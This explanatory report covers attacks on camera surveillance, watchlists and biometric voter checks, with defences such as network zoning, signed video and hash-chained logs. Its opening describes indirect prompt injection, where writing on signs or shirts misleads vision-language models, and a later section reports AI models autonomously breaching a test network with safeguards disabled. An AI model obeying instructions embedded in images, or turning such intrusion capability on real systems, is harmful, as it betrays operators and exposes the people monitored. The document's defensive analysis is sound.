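Some surveillance systems describe or search footage with a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input and produces text. Writing in the scene can mislead such a model. In 2021, OpenAI researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and their CLIP model, an early network linking pictures and text, classified the apple as an iPod.

Newer models can also follow instructions, so text in an image can mislead them. They receive the operator's request and the image as one stream of data, with no reliable boundary between the two, and may treat words on a sign or shirt as part of their instructions. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It needs no optimised pattern, but the text must be legible in the image.

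Developers can train models to report text in pictures rather than act on it, but training doesn't guarantee that they will. Limiting what the model can do is safer. If it can describe footage but can't cancel an alert or delete a recording, a successful trick produces one bad description, which an operator can check against the video. A conventional person detector running alongside the model would also be unaffected by the meaning of the words. Removing all writing from the picture before the model receives it would be a cruder defence, because the operator could no longer search for a shop name or a van's markings.

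### Fugitives and protesters

The same face paint could help a murder suspect avoid a watchlist and a protester avoid unlawful tracking. Researchers classify such techniques both as attacks and as privacy protection. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of privacy methods, lists Sharif's spectacles and later wearable attacks as ways to protect a face.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues defend their face paint as a tool for lawful protests and other public events. They accept that criminals could use it, but argue that covering the face is simpler and more effective. They say the paint should make mass surveillance more expensive, not provide complete anonymity. Defenders of the paint can add that a court may take years to rule that tracking was unlawful, and by then the police already know who attended.

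The case against evading cameras is that the same methods work whatever a person's reason for using them. Watchlists may include violent suspects and missing children, and if everyone decides for themselves which surveillance is legitimate, the people with the most to hide have the strongest reason to opt out. Publishing a working method also helps people who could not have developed it. Researchers have handled this risk in different ways. Zhu and colleagues released their code, Leonenkova and colleagues informed the camera's manufacturer, and Borsukiewicz and colleagues withheld their pictures of painted faces. The Luxembourg Army funded the face-paint study, which also mentions military uses.

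The argument that criminals gain little is fairly convincing for face paint, since a mask works better. It is weaker for clothing that defeats an unattended intruder alarm, because a mask would not help there. For protesters, the bigger danger may be overconfidence, as with altered photographs. If the pattern fails at just one camera in a city centre, that may be enough to identify them.

Most laws on face covering predate these patterns. France's 2010 law forbids clothing intended to conceal the face in public, with exceptions such as health and festivals. Germany's federal assembly law is broader in one respect, because it forbids demonstrators to appear in a way that is both suited to and aimed at preventing identification. This could include face paint that leaves a person recognisable to friends. In England and Wales, section 60AA of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994 lets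 police in an authorised area order people to remove items worn mainly to conceal their identity. American rules vary by place. New York State repealed its general mask ban in 2020, but Nassau County, within the state, adopted its own in 2024. A rule about covering the face would probably not apply to an outfit that hides its wearer from a person detector but leaves the face bare.

Drivers have much less freedom, because a license plate exists to identify the vehicle. British regulations forbid treating a plate in a way that makes it harder to read or photograph. California bans selling or using products that obscure plates from electronic readers used by police or toll roads. These rules apply whatever the driver's motive, so someone who objects to plate tracking has to challenge the collection or storage of the data instead.

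## Tampering with cameras, watchlists and records

Someone who can log in to a surveillance network can turn a camera away or take their name off the watchlist, so they don't need patterned clothing to fool the recognition software. A camera network is an ordinary computer system in which each camera is a small computer that sends video to a server. The server searches the video for people on the watchlist and logs what it did. An outsider who breaks in and an employee with a password can do much the same damage, though the employee's logins look normal.

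| Target | What an intruder or insider can do | What the operator may notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Camera | Watch through it, turn it away, blur the picture, or use it to reach other machines | A camera that points the wrong way |
| Video stream | Cut it, delay it or replace it with old footage | A gap, or nothing if the replacement is good |
| Watchlist | Add or remove a person, or attach the wrong face to a name | Nothing until police stop the wrong person |
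| Log | Delete or rewrite the entries about any of these | Nothing without a separate copy |

In most known incidents, intruders watched without altering anything. That may partly be because stolen footage tends to turn up in leaks and news reports, while a careful alteration leaves little evidence.

### Cameras that strangers could open

Verkada, an American company, sells security cameras that customers manage over the internet. In March 2021 a hacker got into a support staff account with administrator rights, according to the security company Duo. A flaw in the customer support server let the hacker raise those rights to the highest level, which gave the hacker access to live video from more than 150,000 cameras, some of them in psychiatric hospitals and women's health clinics.

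Verkada replied that it had evidence of access to only some of the cameras of 97 customers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verkada Facing Penalty After Hackers Viewed Sensitive Video Footage*. Both figures can be right, since the larger counts the cameras within the hacker's reach and the smaller covers those the hacker seems to have opened. The larger figure is the better measure of the design's risk, because one support account gave access to every customer's cameras.

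The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that Verkada had failed to require unique and complex passwords, adequately encrypt customer data or set up secure network controls. An outside consultant had assessed Verkada's security in February 2021, and the complaint alleges that the company left the flaws unfixed, The Record reported. A settlement in September 2024 requires Verkada to run a comprehensive security programme and undergo regular outside assessments, according to the Justice Department. Verkada also paid a $2.95 million penalty for breaking a law on marketing e-mail.

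In late 2025 the YouTuber Benn Jordan and the security researcher Jon Gaines found live video and control panels from at least 60 of Flock Safety's Condor cameras on the open internet. Flock supplies cameras to American police, and the Condor model can turn, zoom in on faces and follow people. 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves* describes how anyone could watch, download 30 days of recordings, change the settings and see the log files without a password. A reporter confirmed the exposure by standing under a camera in Bakersfield, California, and watching the live picture on a phone. According to the television station WPTV, outsiders could also delete video.

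Flock told 404 Media that the exposure was "a limited misconfiguration on a very small number of devices" and that it had fixed the problem. Sixty cameras is a small number, but people could delete video and change settings, which made the exposure more serious than a leak. If police want to use footage from one of those cameras in court, they may have to show that nobody tampered with it while the camera was exposed.

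Security engineer Paul Marrapese scanned the internet in 2026 and found nearly three million unprotected camera feeds, Kang and Mednick (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent*. Many owners never change the manufacturer's password, and others have no easy way to update thousands of devices on poles. According to Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran*, Marrapese found software flaws in 2019 that gave him full control without a password. The flaws affected millions of cheap cameras sold under dozens of brand names.

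### Mexico City and Tehran

An audit by the US Justice Department's inspector general says that in 2018, a person connected to "El Chapo's" Sinaloa drug cartel told an FBI agent that the cartel had hired a hacker. The hacker had watched people entering and leaving the US embassy in Mexico City and picked out an FBI official who worked there. He used the official's phone number to obtain call records and the phone's location. According to the FBI, he also used the city's camera system to follow the official and identify the people the official met. The case agent told the auditors that the cartel then intimidated potential sources and witnesses and killed some of them.

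The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025) attributes this whole account to the FBI and its informant, and does not explain how the hacker got access to the cameras. He may have broken in or paid someone who already had access, and software updates would stop only a break-in. MS-ISAC's *Countering Ubiquitous Technical Surveillance* (2025), guidance for American police that discusses the audit, puts rigorous cybersecurity standards first among its recommendations.

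The most serious known case is from Tehran. On 28 February 2026, an airstrike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Kang and Mednick report that Israel had used hacked street cameras, among other intelligence, to track him. They cite two anonymous sources, an intelligence official with knowledge of the operation and a person briefed on it. The second source said that Israel had been able to access almost all of Tehran's traffic cameras for years and had copied their data to servers in Israel. At least one camera showed where people parked near the leadership compound.

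Israel's government didn't respond to the Associated Press, so the account of how extensive the hacking was depends on these sources and on similar reporting by the Financial Times. Earlier events make that account plausible. In 2022 a group claimed to have hacked more than 5,000 cameras around Tehran and published gigabytes of footage. In September 2025 a senior Iranian politician said publicly that Israel controlled all the cameras at the city's intersections. Iran had installed the cameras in response to waves of protests, and used those in the subway to detect women without a headscarf.

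### Dividing the network

Security researcher Matt Brown told Scientific American that he suspects Tehran's cameras were on a private network, closed to the internet. Such networks are hard to enter, but their designers often assume that no attacker will get in, so they leave the cameras without passwords. A single insider can also compromise a closed network, as Marrapese points out.

A large network has too many ways in for that assumption to hold. Suppose that a city has 10,000 cameras and that each has a 0.1% chance of falling to an attacker in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one falls is

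$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{10{,}000} \approx 99.995\%$$

Operators should plan for an attacker controlling a camera inside the network. They can divide the network into zones separated by firewalls that pass only the traffic each zone needs. A camera must send video to the recording server, but it doesn't need to connect to other cameras, the watchlist or the internet. Administrators can connect through a single gateway that requires two-factor authentication, and operators can keep the supplier's maintenance account disabled until it is needed. At Verkada, separating customers' systems from one another would have limited what a single support account could access.

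Dividing the network into zones slows repairs, because a technician can no longer reach every device from one desk. Zones also don't protect data that has to pass between them. An intruder who takes over the recording server gets all the video it receives. Some newer cameras also send templates, which are digital representations of faces, so the intruder might collect those too.

### Replaced footage and signed video

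If a network doesn't authenticate its video, anyone who controls a machine between the camera and the server can replace the live picture with a recording of an empty corridor. Encrypting the connection stops most of these attacks, but an administrator can still edit the video once it is on the server.

Signed video protects the recording as well. The camera holds a secret key in a tamper-resistant chip and divides its video into short segments. For each segment *v* it computes a hash and signs it together with the segment's number, the time and the camera's identity:

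$$\sigma_i = \text{Sign}_K\big(H(v_i),\; i,\; t_i,\; \text{camera}\big)$$

Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the camera can produce it. If someone edits a frame, the hash no longer matches. If someone deletes segment 41, the segment numbers jump from 40 to 42. Replayed footage of yesterday's empty corridor carries yesterday's time and an old segment number, so the server can reject it if it is presented as live.

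Digitally signing video adds little data. In a common scheme, each signature takes 64 bytes, so one per second adds about 5.5 megabytes a day to the roughly 43 gigabytes that a camera records at four megabits per second. Managing the keys is harder, because the operator needs a trustworthy list of which key belongs to which camera and has to cancel the key of any stolen camera. Recompressing a recording or blurring a bystander's face breaks the signature, so police have to keep the original with any edited copy.

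A valid signature shows that a certain key signed the segment and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the scene was real. If an attacker holds a screen in front of the lens, the camera will sign the picture on the screen. It also can't show that the camera was where the operator's map puts it, or that its clock was right, since an intruder may be able to change the time. An intruder who controls the camera's software can feed false images to the chip for signing, as with the modified phones that defeat identity checks. A gap between segments shows that footage is missing, but not whether the cause was a power cut or deliberate deletion.

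### The fugitive list in Buenos Aires

The best-documented dispute over a watchlist concerns the operators of a system in Buenos Aires, not an intruder. On 25 April 2019 the city switched on its Fugitive Facial Recognition System, which could run on 300 cameras at a time. The system was to search only for people in CONARC, a national database of court warrants. The prosecutors' office, the Ministerio Público Fiscal (2023), later stated that officials needed a court order to add images of anyone else.

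CONARC contains no photographs. Each morning the system downloaded the day's changes and sent any new identity number to the national population register, RENAPER, which returned a face. Errors in CONARC could cause false arrests even if the face matching was perfect. If a court clerk mistyped one digit of a fugitive's number, RENAPER would return a stranger's photograph, and the system would flag that stranger as the fugitive.

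A court ruling in *O.D.I.A. y otros contra GCBA sobre amparo* (2022) describes several stops caused by bad records. In June 2019 police stopped a passenger in an underground station over a 2002 armed robbery case, apparently because somebody had entered the wrong identity number. The passenger was released after more than three hours, but the mistaken warrant was still in CONARC in September, despite official requests to remove it. In October 2020 the national authorities suspended the database to clean it up, and cut it from 46,000 records to 33,000.

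The city blamed the CONARC database for the wrongful stops and said its own system had produced no false positives since adjustments in September 2019. The judge rejected this defence because the law linked the system to CONARC and the two had to work safely together.

The larger dispute was about people who had no warrant against them. In November 2021 Judge Roberto Gallardo inspected the monitoring centre and asked whether someone could type in an identity number by hand to obtain a person's face. Gastón Navarro, the city's undersecretary for technology, said no, and the security minister described the import as automatic, with no room for discretion. Gallardo then obtained RENAPER's records, which showed that the city police had made almost 10 million queries about 7.5 million people, according to *The Court of Appeals of the City of Buenos Aires* (2023), a statement by CELS, a human rights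 organisation that took part in the case. A CELS lawyer said in Canal Abierto's *Revés judicial para el Gran Hermano porteño* (2023) that the state had only about 40,000 registered fugitives. Gallardo found that the city had obtained the data of people including President Alberto Fernández and Vice-President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner, as El Marplatense's *La Justicia detectó el uso irregular de datos biométricos en CABA* reported.

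The 7.5 million people were not necessarily on the watchlist. The city's agreement with RENAPER also covered identifying people in criminal investigations, and a city official told the judge that the recognition system could hold no more than 100,000 records. RENAPER's log could not be used to check who was on the watchlist, because all the ministry's queries came through one connection and the log didn't record their purpose or the channel they came from. For each person, it recorded the number of queries and the time of the last one.

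CELS reports that an expert examination in July 2022 found police had used the system to search for more than 15,000 people who were not in CONARC, a list of 40,000 people. These unlawful searches are hard to reconcile with the officials' account of a closed, automatic process.

The city's deputy head of government, Emmanuel Ferrario, dismissed the spying allegations as a shoddy operation by political opponents and said that facial recognition had led to the arrest of more than 2,000 murderers and rapists, according to El Cronista's *El vicejefe de Gobierno porteño cruzó a Milei*. The security minister had given Gallardo a similar number but spoke only of "delincuentes", or criminals. The ruling lists answers from courts, most of which had not used the system or had no data on it, though a few called it useful.

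The city turned the system off in April 2020 because people were wearing masks, and Gallardo formally suspended it in April 2022. That July the city's highest court removed him from the case and upheld the city's appeal against the suspension, according to La Nación's *Reconocimiento facial* (2022). In September his successor, Elena Liberatori, ruled that the city had introduced the system unconstitutionally. The legislature had never set up the committee to supervise it, the ministry's internal auditor had played no part, and the ombudsman could not do the job the rules assigned. The city pointed to an audit agreement with a university, but it had signed the agreement two years after the launch, when the system was already off.

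An appeal court upheld the ruling in April 2023. Before restarting the system, the city must have working oversight bodies, investigate whether the system affects some groups differently, and tell the public about its operation. According to *Reconocimiento facial* (Brodersen, 2025), the system was still suspended at the end of 2025, while several provinces were introducing similar ones.

### Controlling changes to a watchlist

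A simple comparison could have exposed the extra names in Buenos Aires. If *W* is the set of people on the watchlist and *L* the set with a current warrant, an auditor needs to see

$$W \setminus L \quad \text{and} \quad L \setminus W$$

Comparing the cameras' watchlist with the court's warrant database reveals people the system is searching for without authority, and wanted people whom someone has left out or removed. A computer can compare lists of 40,000 names in seconds. It should do this every day, using copies from the same hour, and send the result to someone outside the police. The check can't detect a false warrant in the court's database, and it works only if the police hand over the list the cameras actually use.

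Manual changes to the watchlist need approval from two people. One officer proposes the change and cites the warrant, and a second, preferably from another department, checks the warrant and the photograph. Each signs with a personal key, and the matching server refuses to load any record without both signatures. Otherwise, a database administrator could bypass the procedure by writing directly to the table. Removals also need both approvals. An insider may find them easier to sell than additions because nobody would notice a missing alert.

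Colluding officers can defeat the two-officer rule, and a busy second officer may sign without looking. Getting a second signature also takes time that police may not have. The Buenos Aires security minister told Gallardo about a missing child who might have taken a train into the city. A children's judge and the ombudsman of the surrounding province wanted the system to search for the child, but officials found no lawful way to add a minor. The child later turned up. An emergency procedure could allow one officer to add a missing person for a short period, such as 12 hours, with the record expiring unless a second officer confirmed it. Expiry dates would also have helped people whose records stayed in CONARC for months after their warrants were cancelled.

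### A log that reveals deletions

An insider who adds or removes a name will want to delete the log entry too. In an append-only log, the software can add entries but not change old ones. An administrator with full control of the machine can get around this restriction, so the log also needs a way to reveal tampering. One is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash depends on the one before:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\, e_i)$$

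Here *e* is the entry and *H* is the hash function. A toy version, simple enough to check by hand, multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number of the watchlist record, and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 0.

| Entry | Calculation | Hash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Officer A adds record 417 | 7 × 0 + 417 = 417 | 417 |
| Officer B removes record 305 | 7 × 417 + 305 = 3,224 | 224 |
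| Officer A adds record 128 | 7 × 224 + 128 = 1,696 | 696 |

Suppose officer B deletes the second entry. The third now follows directly from the first, so its hash should be 047, the last three digits of 7 × 417 + 128 = 3,047. The hash in the log is still 696, so the deletion is visible.

If B controls the log, he can replace 696 with 047 and make the chain consistent again. The operator therefore has to regularly send the latest hash to somebody B can't influence, such as a court or an ombudsman. Anyone who compares that copy with the log will see the numbers differ. With the toy function, B could still cheat by changing the last entry to record 777, because 7 × 417 + 777 = 3,696 also ends in 696. With a real hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find such a substitute.

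An insider can rewrite entries undetected until the next outside copy is made, so if copies go out once an hour, he can alter up to an hour of entries. The chain shows that someone deleted an entry but can't restore it, so the operator also needs a backup. Chaining also doesn't correct entries that were false or incomplete when written. Even if RENAPER had chained its log in Buenos Aires, the entries would have lacked the police's reason for each query.

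Checking a whole chain takes time when the log is long, so engineers can instead arrange the hashes in a tree, where each hash covers two below it. In a log of 10 million queries, an auditor who holds the top hash can confirm that a particular query is present using only 24 other hashes, because a tree with 24 levels of branching has room for 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, queries. To comply with privacy law, the operator can keep names in a separate file and log only a hash of each name combined with a random number. The operator can then erase a name from the file without breaking the chain.

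### Intrusion by AI models

Breaking into a well-defended network used to take skilled people days or weeks. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported that two OpenAI models could do it without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the test, a simulated company network that was the hardest the institute had built. Its designers had reviewed its security and had not planted a way in. Both models compromised it in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. No model had completed even the institute's test on a small, weakly defended network until April.

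Three conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the safeguards meant to stop the public versions from helping with intrusions. Nobody was defending the network. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than the designers intended.

None of these conditions should much reassure the operator of a street camera network. Safeguards don't restrain a government with its own models, or anyone using a capable model whose weights are free to download. Many camera networks have nobody watching for intruders at night. An attacker could also realistically start with extra access by opening a roadside cabinet, buying a technician's password or finding a camera through a search engine. The simulated network was a company's rather than a city's, so the result doesn't give a success rate for attacks on cameras. But that network had strong security controls,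 while many cameras run old software with known flaws.

The price also changes which targets are worth attacking. At $168 a run, an attacker could try 100 city networks for $16,800, if each were as hard to attack as AISI's and took one run. Until now, a small town's cameras have been partly protected because they weren't worth a skilled intruder's time.

Defenders can test their systems with the same models to find weaknesses before someone else does. Brookhaven, a city in Georgia that has a $348,000 contract with Flock for equipment including 64 Condor cameras, could easily afford a few such tests a year. Fixing the weaknesses costs more. An operator can install an update if the manufacturer still issues them, but many cheap cameras stay in use long after the updates stop. The operator should replace those cameras or put them in a network zone where they can reach only the recording server.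 Watchlist approvals and the outside copy of the log should be kept on machines that no camera can contact.

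## Voter registers and identity checks at polling stations

Insiders can tamper with a voter register much as they can with a watchlist, but in an election the errors must be corrected before the polls close. Police can release a wrongly stopped passenger within hours, whereas a voter whom the machine still rejects at closing time loses that vote for good. An attacker can therefore gain as much by keeping the other side's supporters from voting as by impersonating voters, for example by disabling the machines at polling stations where those supporters vote.

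### From registration to the accreditation total

*Cybersecurity and Voter Registration* (Chanussot and Chaudhary, 2022), a briefing paper from the International Foundation for Electoral Systems, describes how a voter's data moves from registration to election day. A clerk records the data on a laptop or tablet and sends it to a national data centre, over a network or on a storage device such as a flash drive. The election authority checks the data, searches the whole database for duplicates and displays a provisional list for voters to correct. It then prints the final list or loads it onto the devices that will check voters on election day. In Nigeria, the number of people those devices accept, called the accreditation total, also limits how many votes a polling station can report.

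The table shows who could gain from each kind of error.

| Step | From a false acceptance | From a false rejection | From a breakdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Registration | Officials who enrol invented people | A party whose rivals' supporters can't enrol | A party whose own supporters registered early |
| Deduplication | Anyone enrolled twice | A party whose rivals' supporters lose their records as supposed duplicates | Anyone with a second record that nobody has found yet |
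| Loading of devices | An insider who adds names to one station's list | An insider who drops names from it | A party that wants voting there to start late |
| Check on the day | Impostors, and officials who vote for absent people | A party that is unpopular with the people the machine rejects | A party that gains from low turnout there, or from a weaker check |
| Accreditation total | Officials who need room for extra ballots | Anyone who wants the result cancelled for having too many votes | Officials whose extra ballots the total would have exposed |

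When Chanussot and Chaudhary wrote, attacks on registration systems did not appear to have fundamentally changed any election result. However, biometric systems had accidentally let people register twice and failed to recognise voters at the polls. Chanussot and Chaudhary warned that someone who caused such errors deliberately, on a large enough scale, could affect an outcome.

### Invented faces in Nigeria's register

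Nigeria elects its president and National Assembly on 16 January 2027. In October 2026, its Independent National Electoral Commission (INEC) put the preliminary register online, and screenshots soon circulated of entries whose photographs looked AI-generated. *INEC ICT director reveals how AI-generated photos entered voter register* (Agbo, 2026) reports that INEC's technology director, Lawrence Bayode, said some registration officers had used their own logins to add irregular records. *INEC flags 268 voter records over suspected AI-generated photos* (Innocent, 2026) reports that the deduplication system had flagged 268 records and that some people had allegedly misused a special registration route for voters with missing fingers. By 11 November, INEC had removed the fake photographs it had found and had identified staff in about ten states, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026).

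People who have lost their fingers need that special route to register, but it leaves the face as the only biometric, which makes it easier to enrol an invented person. The 268 records are a tiny share of a register that held more than 93 million voters in 2023. However, they are only the ones the software detected, and deduplication can miss invented people.

INEC says that AI-generated names and photographs can't pass the check at the polling station, according to ThisDay's *2027* (2026). That is a good answer if the presiding officer is honest, since nobody has the invented face. But a dishonest officer could hold the picture up to the device, and then only the device's liveness check could stop the fraud. INEC doesn't appear to have published error rates for that check. Putting real voters' photographs online creates the same risk for them. INEC could reduce it by showing photographs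 only at registration centres, where voters and parties can still challenge an entry.

Removing records can do as much harm as adding them. Guinea used software that analysed facial features to find children on its voter roll and remove them. Such software could also take the vote from an adult who looks young, and Chanussot and Chaudhary advise caution with it. Ordinary data matching has caused similar errors. In 2017 and 2018, many people in Wisconsin received letters because records such as driving licences suggested that they had moved away. Those wrongly listed as having moved were more likely to belong to ethnic minorities, according to Privacy International's *Voter Disenfranchisement*.

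An insider can alter the voter lists on the devices more easily than the national register, because he can target a few polling stations and leave the central copy intact. The commission can guard against this by publishing a hash of each station's list and having the device display the hash of the list it holds, so that party agents can compare the two before voting starts. The agents need training to do this. A matching hash shows only that the station has the list the commission issued, and that list may still be wrong. Altered software could also make a device display the published hash while using a different list.

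### Uganda, 15 January 2026

Three weeks before its general election, Uganda made biometric verification compulsory for voters. Regulations published on 24 December 2025 said that no voter could receive a ballot paper without it, and a presiding officer who didn't use the system faced a fine, up to three months in prison, or both, according to Plus News. The machines had failed widely in 2016, and an internet shutdown had disabled them in 2021. The new kits worked offline, with voters' data loaded in each district. They read fingerprints first and used facial recognition if that failed. The Electoral Commission bought 109,142 kits, enough for two at each of 50,739 polling stations and several thousand spares.

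Voting was due to start at 7 a.m., but The Observer reported that the kits wouldn't activate at many stations. A polling assistant in Kampala told voters that staff were waiting for a code from the commission. In one parish of Wakiso District, 17 polling stations received none of their 34 kits. At about 9:30 the commission told officials to use the paper register wherever a kit failed. Voting began around then in many areas and closer to midday in others.

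President Yoweri Museveni, aged 81, voted after a kit rejected his fingerprints but accepted his face. He thought his fingers might have been at a different angle when he enrolled, according to allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026). This was an ordinary false non-match, and the face check resolved it as intended. The kits that never started were a largely separate problem.

Nobody seriously disputes the late start, the missing codes or the switch to paper, but the two commissions describe the cause differently. The Uganda Human Rights Commission reported "widespread technical failures" and said the kits worked effectively at only a limited number of the stations it visited, according to Kabayo's *UHRC audit of 2026 polls reveals logistical gaps, technology failures*. In the Electoral Commission's account, which allAfrica republished from the Nile Post and which relies partly on anonymous sources, the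 machines were sound but operators and access codes arrived late. According to the same account, the kits worked in 16 districts, which is 11% of Uganda's 146.

A working biometric kit cannot check voters' identities without its activation code. The code stops anyone from using a stolen kit early, but it also makes every polling station depend on the office that issues the codes. Someone in that office could delay voting in chosen areas by withholding codes, without breaking into anything. Giving presiding officers the codes in sealed envelopes, to be opened in front of party agents, would reduce this dependence, although someone could open an envelope early.

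The claim of sabotage remains an allegation. Museveni suggested that commission staff might have deliberately failed to submit operators' details in time, and ordered an investigation, whose findings don't appear to be public. An opposition candidate, Robert Kasibante, also alleged sabotage, while another blamed negligence. The locations of the breakdowns don't settle the question. *Uganda's election ends with another term for Museveni* (Oelofse, 2026) reports that they delayed voting in urban opposition strongholds such as Kampala, but Biometric Update's *Biometric equipment failure, internet shutdown mars Uganda election* says they also affected areas that strongly support the government. A list of when each kit received its code would be better evidence, because outsiders could compare it with earlier voting patterns.

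The delays alone probably didn't decide who won. Turnout fell by 6.85 percentage points from 2021, or about 1.5 million voters, and Museveni's official lead over his main rival, Bobi Wine, was about 5.2 million votes. Assuming the official count is right, Museveni would still have led even if the delays had caused the whole fall and every missing voter had backed Wine. Polling stations that switched to paper lost their biometric protection against impersonation and ballot stuffing. African observers reported no evidence of stuffing, but they condemned the intimidation, arrests and abductions of opposition supporters.

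### How 10% and 96% can both be true in Ekiti

Nigeria checks voters with a handheld device called the Bimodal Voter Accreditation System (BVAS). An official scans the voter's card, and the device compares a fingerprint with the stored record. If that fails, it compares the face instead. The electoral commission, INEC, announced at the outset that a voter who failed both checks would not be allowed to vote, according to INEC News.

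In the Ekiti State governorship election on 20 June 2026, BVAS did not recognise the fingerprint or face of a 90-year-old woman who had brought her voter's card. *When Nigeria's Election Technology Cannot Recognize the Voter* (Adisa, 2026) cites her case alongside two observer reports. Yiaga Africa, a Nigerian civil society group, found that some voters were denied accreditation at 10% of the 250 polling units in its statistical sample. An EU-supported observation hub reported 96% BVAS performance across 246 units.

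Yiaga's figure is a share of polling units, not of voters. A unit counts if the device rejected a single person there. If each voter independently has a chance *p* of final rejection and *n* people come to vote, then

$$P(\text{at least one rejection}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If 150 people vote at each unit, a rejection rate of just 0.07% would produce at least one rejection in 10% of units, and a rate of 1% would do so in 78%. At a unit where the machine accepted 149 of 150 people, an observer could reasonably answer yes both to whether it worked and to whether it turned anyone away.

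The calculation suggests that BVAS finally rejected far fewer than 1% of Ekiti's voters, if observers noticed nearly every case and the rejections were spread out. The 25 affected units could have had one rejection each, but a few faulty devices could instead have rejected dozens of people. Yiaga's figure also includes voters whose cards the device couldn't verify, which is a different fault from a failed match.

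Observers found that face recognition failures particularly affected elderly people. In the town of Ikere, some voters went home after the device failed to capture their biometrics (Adelagun, 2026, *BVAS fails to verify some voters' faces in Ikere*). Two months later in Osun State, a 55-year-old man said the device had failed to recognise his face, and had failed again when he came back later.

### What the Electoral Act leaves out

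Nigeria's *Electoral Act, 2026* (National Assembly, 2026) requires voters to be accredited using the Bimodal Voter Accreditation System (BVAS) or another device prescribed by the Independent National Electoral Commission (INEC). Under Section 47(3), if a device stops working and INEC doesn't replace it, the election in that polling unit "shall be cancelled". A new one is held within 24 hours if INEC is satisfied that the unit's result will substantially affect the overall outcome. City Lawyer's *BVAS and the Exclusivity of Digital Accreditation Under the Electoral Act, 2026* concludes that this rules out manual accreditation as an alternative.

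An attacker could exploit the condition for a new election if INEC applies it to each polling unit separately. Disabling the devices in 200 units with 500 voters each would affect 100,000 people, but hardly any single unit could change a national result. INEC can avoid this by applying the condition to all the cancelled units together.

The section on accreditation doesn't cover a working device that rejects an eligible voter, so a 90-year-old whom nobody suspects of fraud may be sent home because a sensor can't read her fingers. Section 57 of the Act gives more protection to a voter whom a party agent accuses of impersonation. The accused person may still vote unless he admits it, and the presiding officer writes "protested against for impersonation" beside the name.

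The Act also requires the presiding officer to cancel a polling unit's result if it reports more votes than accredited voters. This makes it hard to stuff a ballot box without also faking accreditations, but it also means a saboteur can get valid votes cancelled by adding ballots. If 300 people are accredited and all of them vote, one extra ballot paper can cancel all 300 votes. INEC can still declare the overall result if the cancelled votes wouldn't substantially affect it. PLAC's *From Accreditation to Declaration* (2026), a factsheet on the Act, describes how officials use the records from each stage of election day to check the next, so a false accreditation total would make the later checks unreliable too.

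### What INEC has said before January

INEC tested BVAS at 17,676 polling units on 28 November 2026. Its chairman, Joash Amupitan, said that verifying people by fingerprint had been "almost impossible" in earlier trials, but that many now passed the fingerprint check and the rest were accredited by face, according to Iriekpen (2026), in *Nigeria*. Yiaga agreed that the device worked well in the units it observed, but criticised INEC for choosing units with few registered voters and historically low turnout.

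Speed may be a bigger problem than Amupitan's remarks suggest. Yiaga found that processing a voter took one to two minutes on average in 68% of the units it observed, and three to five minutes in another 27%. ThisDay reports that INEC has bought 57,000 new devices and will now assign at most 850 registered voters to each, down from 1,250. At 30% turnout, up to 255 people would use each device. In the six hours that polls are open, a device can process 240 people at a minute and a half each, but only 90 at four minutes each. Everyone in the queue at closing time can still vote, but people with jobs or small children might not wait.

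INEC has issued new *Regulations and Guidelines for the Conduct of Elections* (2026) under the Act. Its *Voter Education & Guidelines* says that BVAS tries a fingerprint and then the face, and gives no further step for someone who fails both. Adisa reports that INEC has publicly said BVAS locks such a voter out.

INEC's older rules, the 2022 guidelines, at least produced a record, because officials marked a voter as "Failed Accreditation" after three failed attempts. Adisa found no public count of the people BVAS turned away in Ekiti or Osun, and calls on INEC to publish one. According to Adara (2026) in *2027 elections*, the campaign group SERAP has separately demanded INEC's technical reports and cybersecurity audits of BVAS.

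Nigeria's Independent National Electoral Commission (INEC) said in November 2025 that its Bimodal Voter Accreditation System (BVAS) had solved identity theft in elections. If nobody counts the voters BVAS wrongly rejects, the public can't weigh that benefit against the harm to eligible voters.

### The fallback dilemma

Suppose that 20 million people come to vote, the false non-match rate (FNMR) is 1% and there is no fallback. Polling stations would then turn away 200,000 eligible voters. If their votes would have split 60 to 40 between two candidates, the first candidate loses a net 40,000 votes. This can happen without anyone planning it, because one candidate is more popular among pensioners or farm workers. Someone who controls the devices' settings could also do it deliberately, by raising the match threshold in chosen districts and blaming poor equipment.

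If voters who failed the fingerprint check then had a face check with the same false non-match rate (FNMR), only 2,000 would still be rejected, assuming the two kinds of failure were independent. But age wears down fingerprints and also makes a face look less like its old photograph, so older voters may be more likely to fail both. If one in ten of those who fail the fingerprint check also fail the face check, 20,000 people would still be rejected. Election officials need a rule for these voters and another for polling stations where no device works.

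An attacker can gain from breaking devices under both a strict rule and a lenient one. Under a strict rule, he breaks them where his opponents live. Six weeks before the vote, Uganda's opposition leader in parliament, Joel Ssenyonyi, warned that machine failures could become a pretext for cancelling results in opposition areas. Under a lenient rule, the attacker breaks devices where his own side runs the polling station, then uses the paper register to cast votes for people who never came. Uganda's sudden switch to paper made this second attack possible, and it disappointed democracy activists who had pushed for biometrics to prevent rigging.

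Defenders of strict rules argue that any manual alternative will become the usual route for fraud, because officials can cause as many "failures" as they need. This is a serious objection to letting stations switch to paper without limit, but a much weaker one to a manual fallback for individual voters at a station whose device is working, because these cases should be rare, and counting them would show if they were not.

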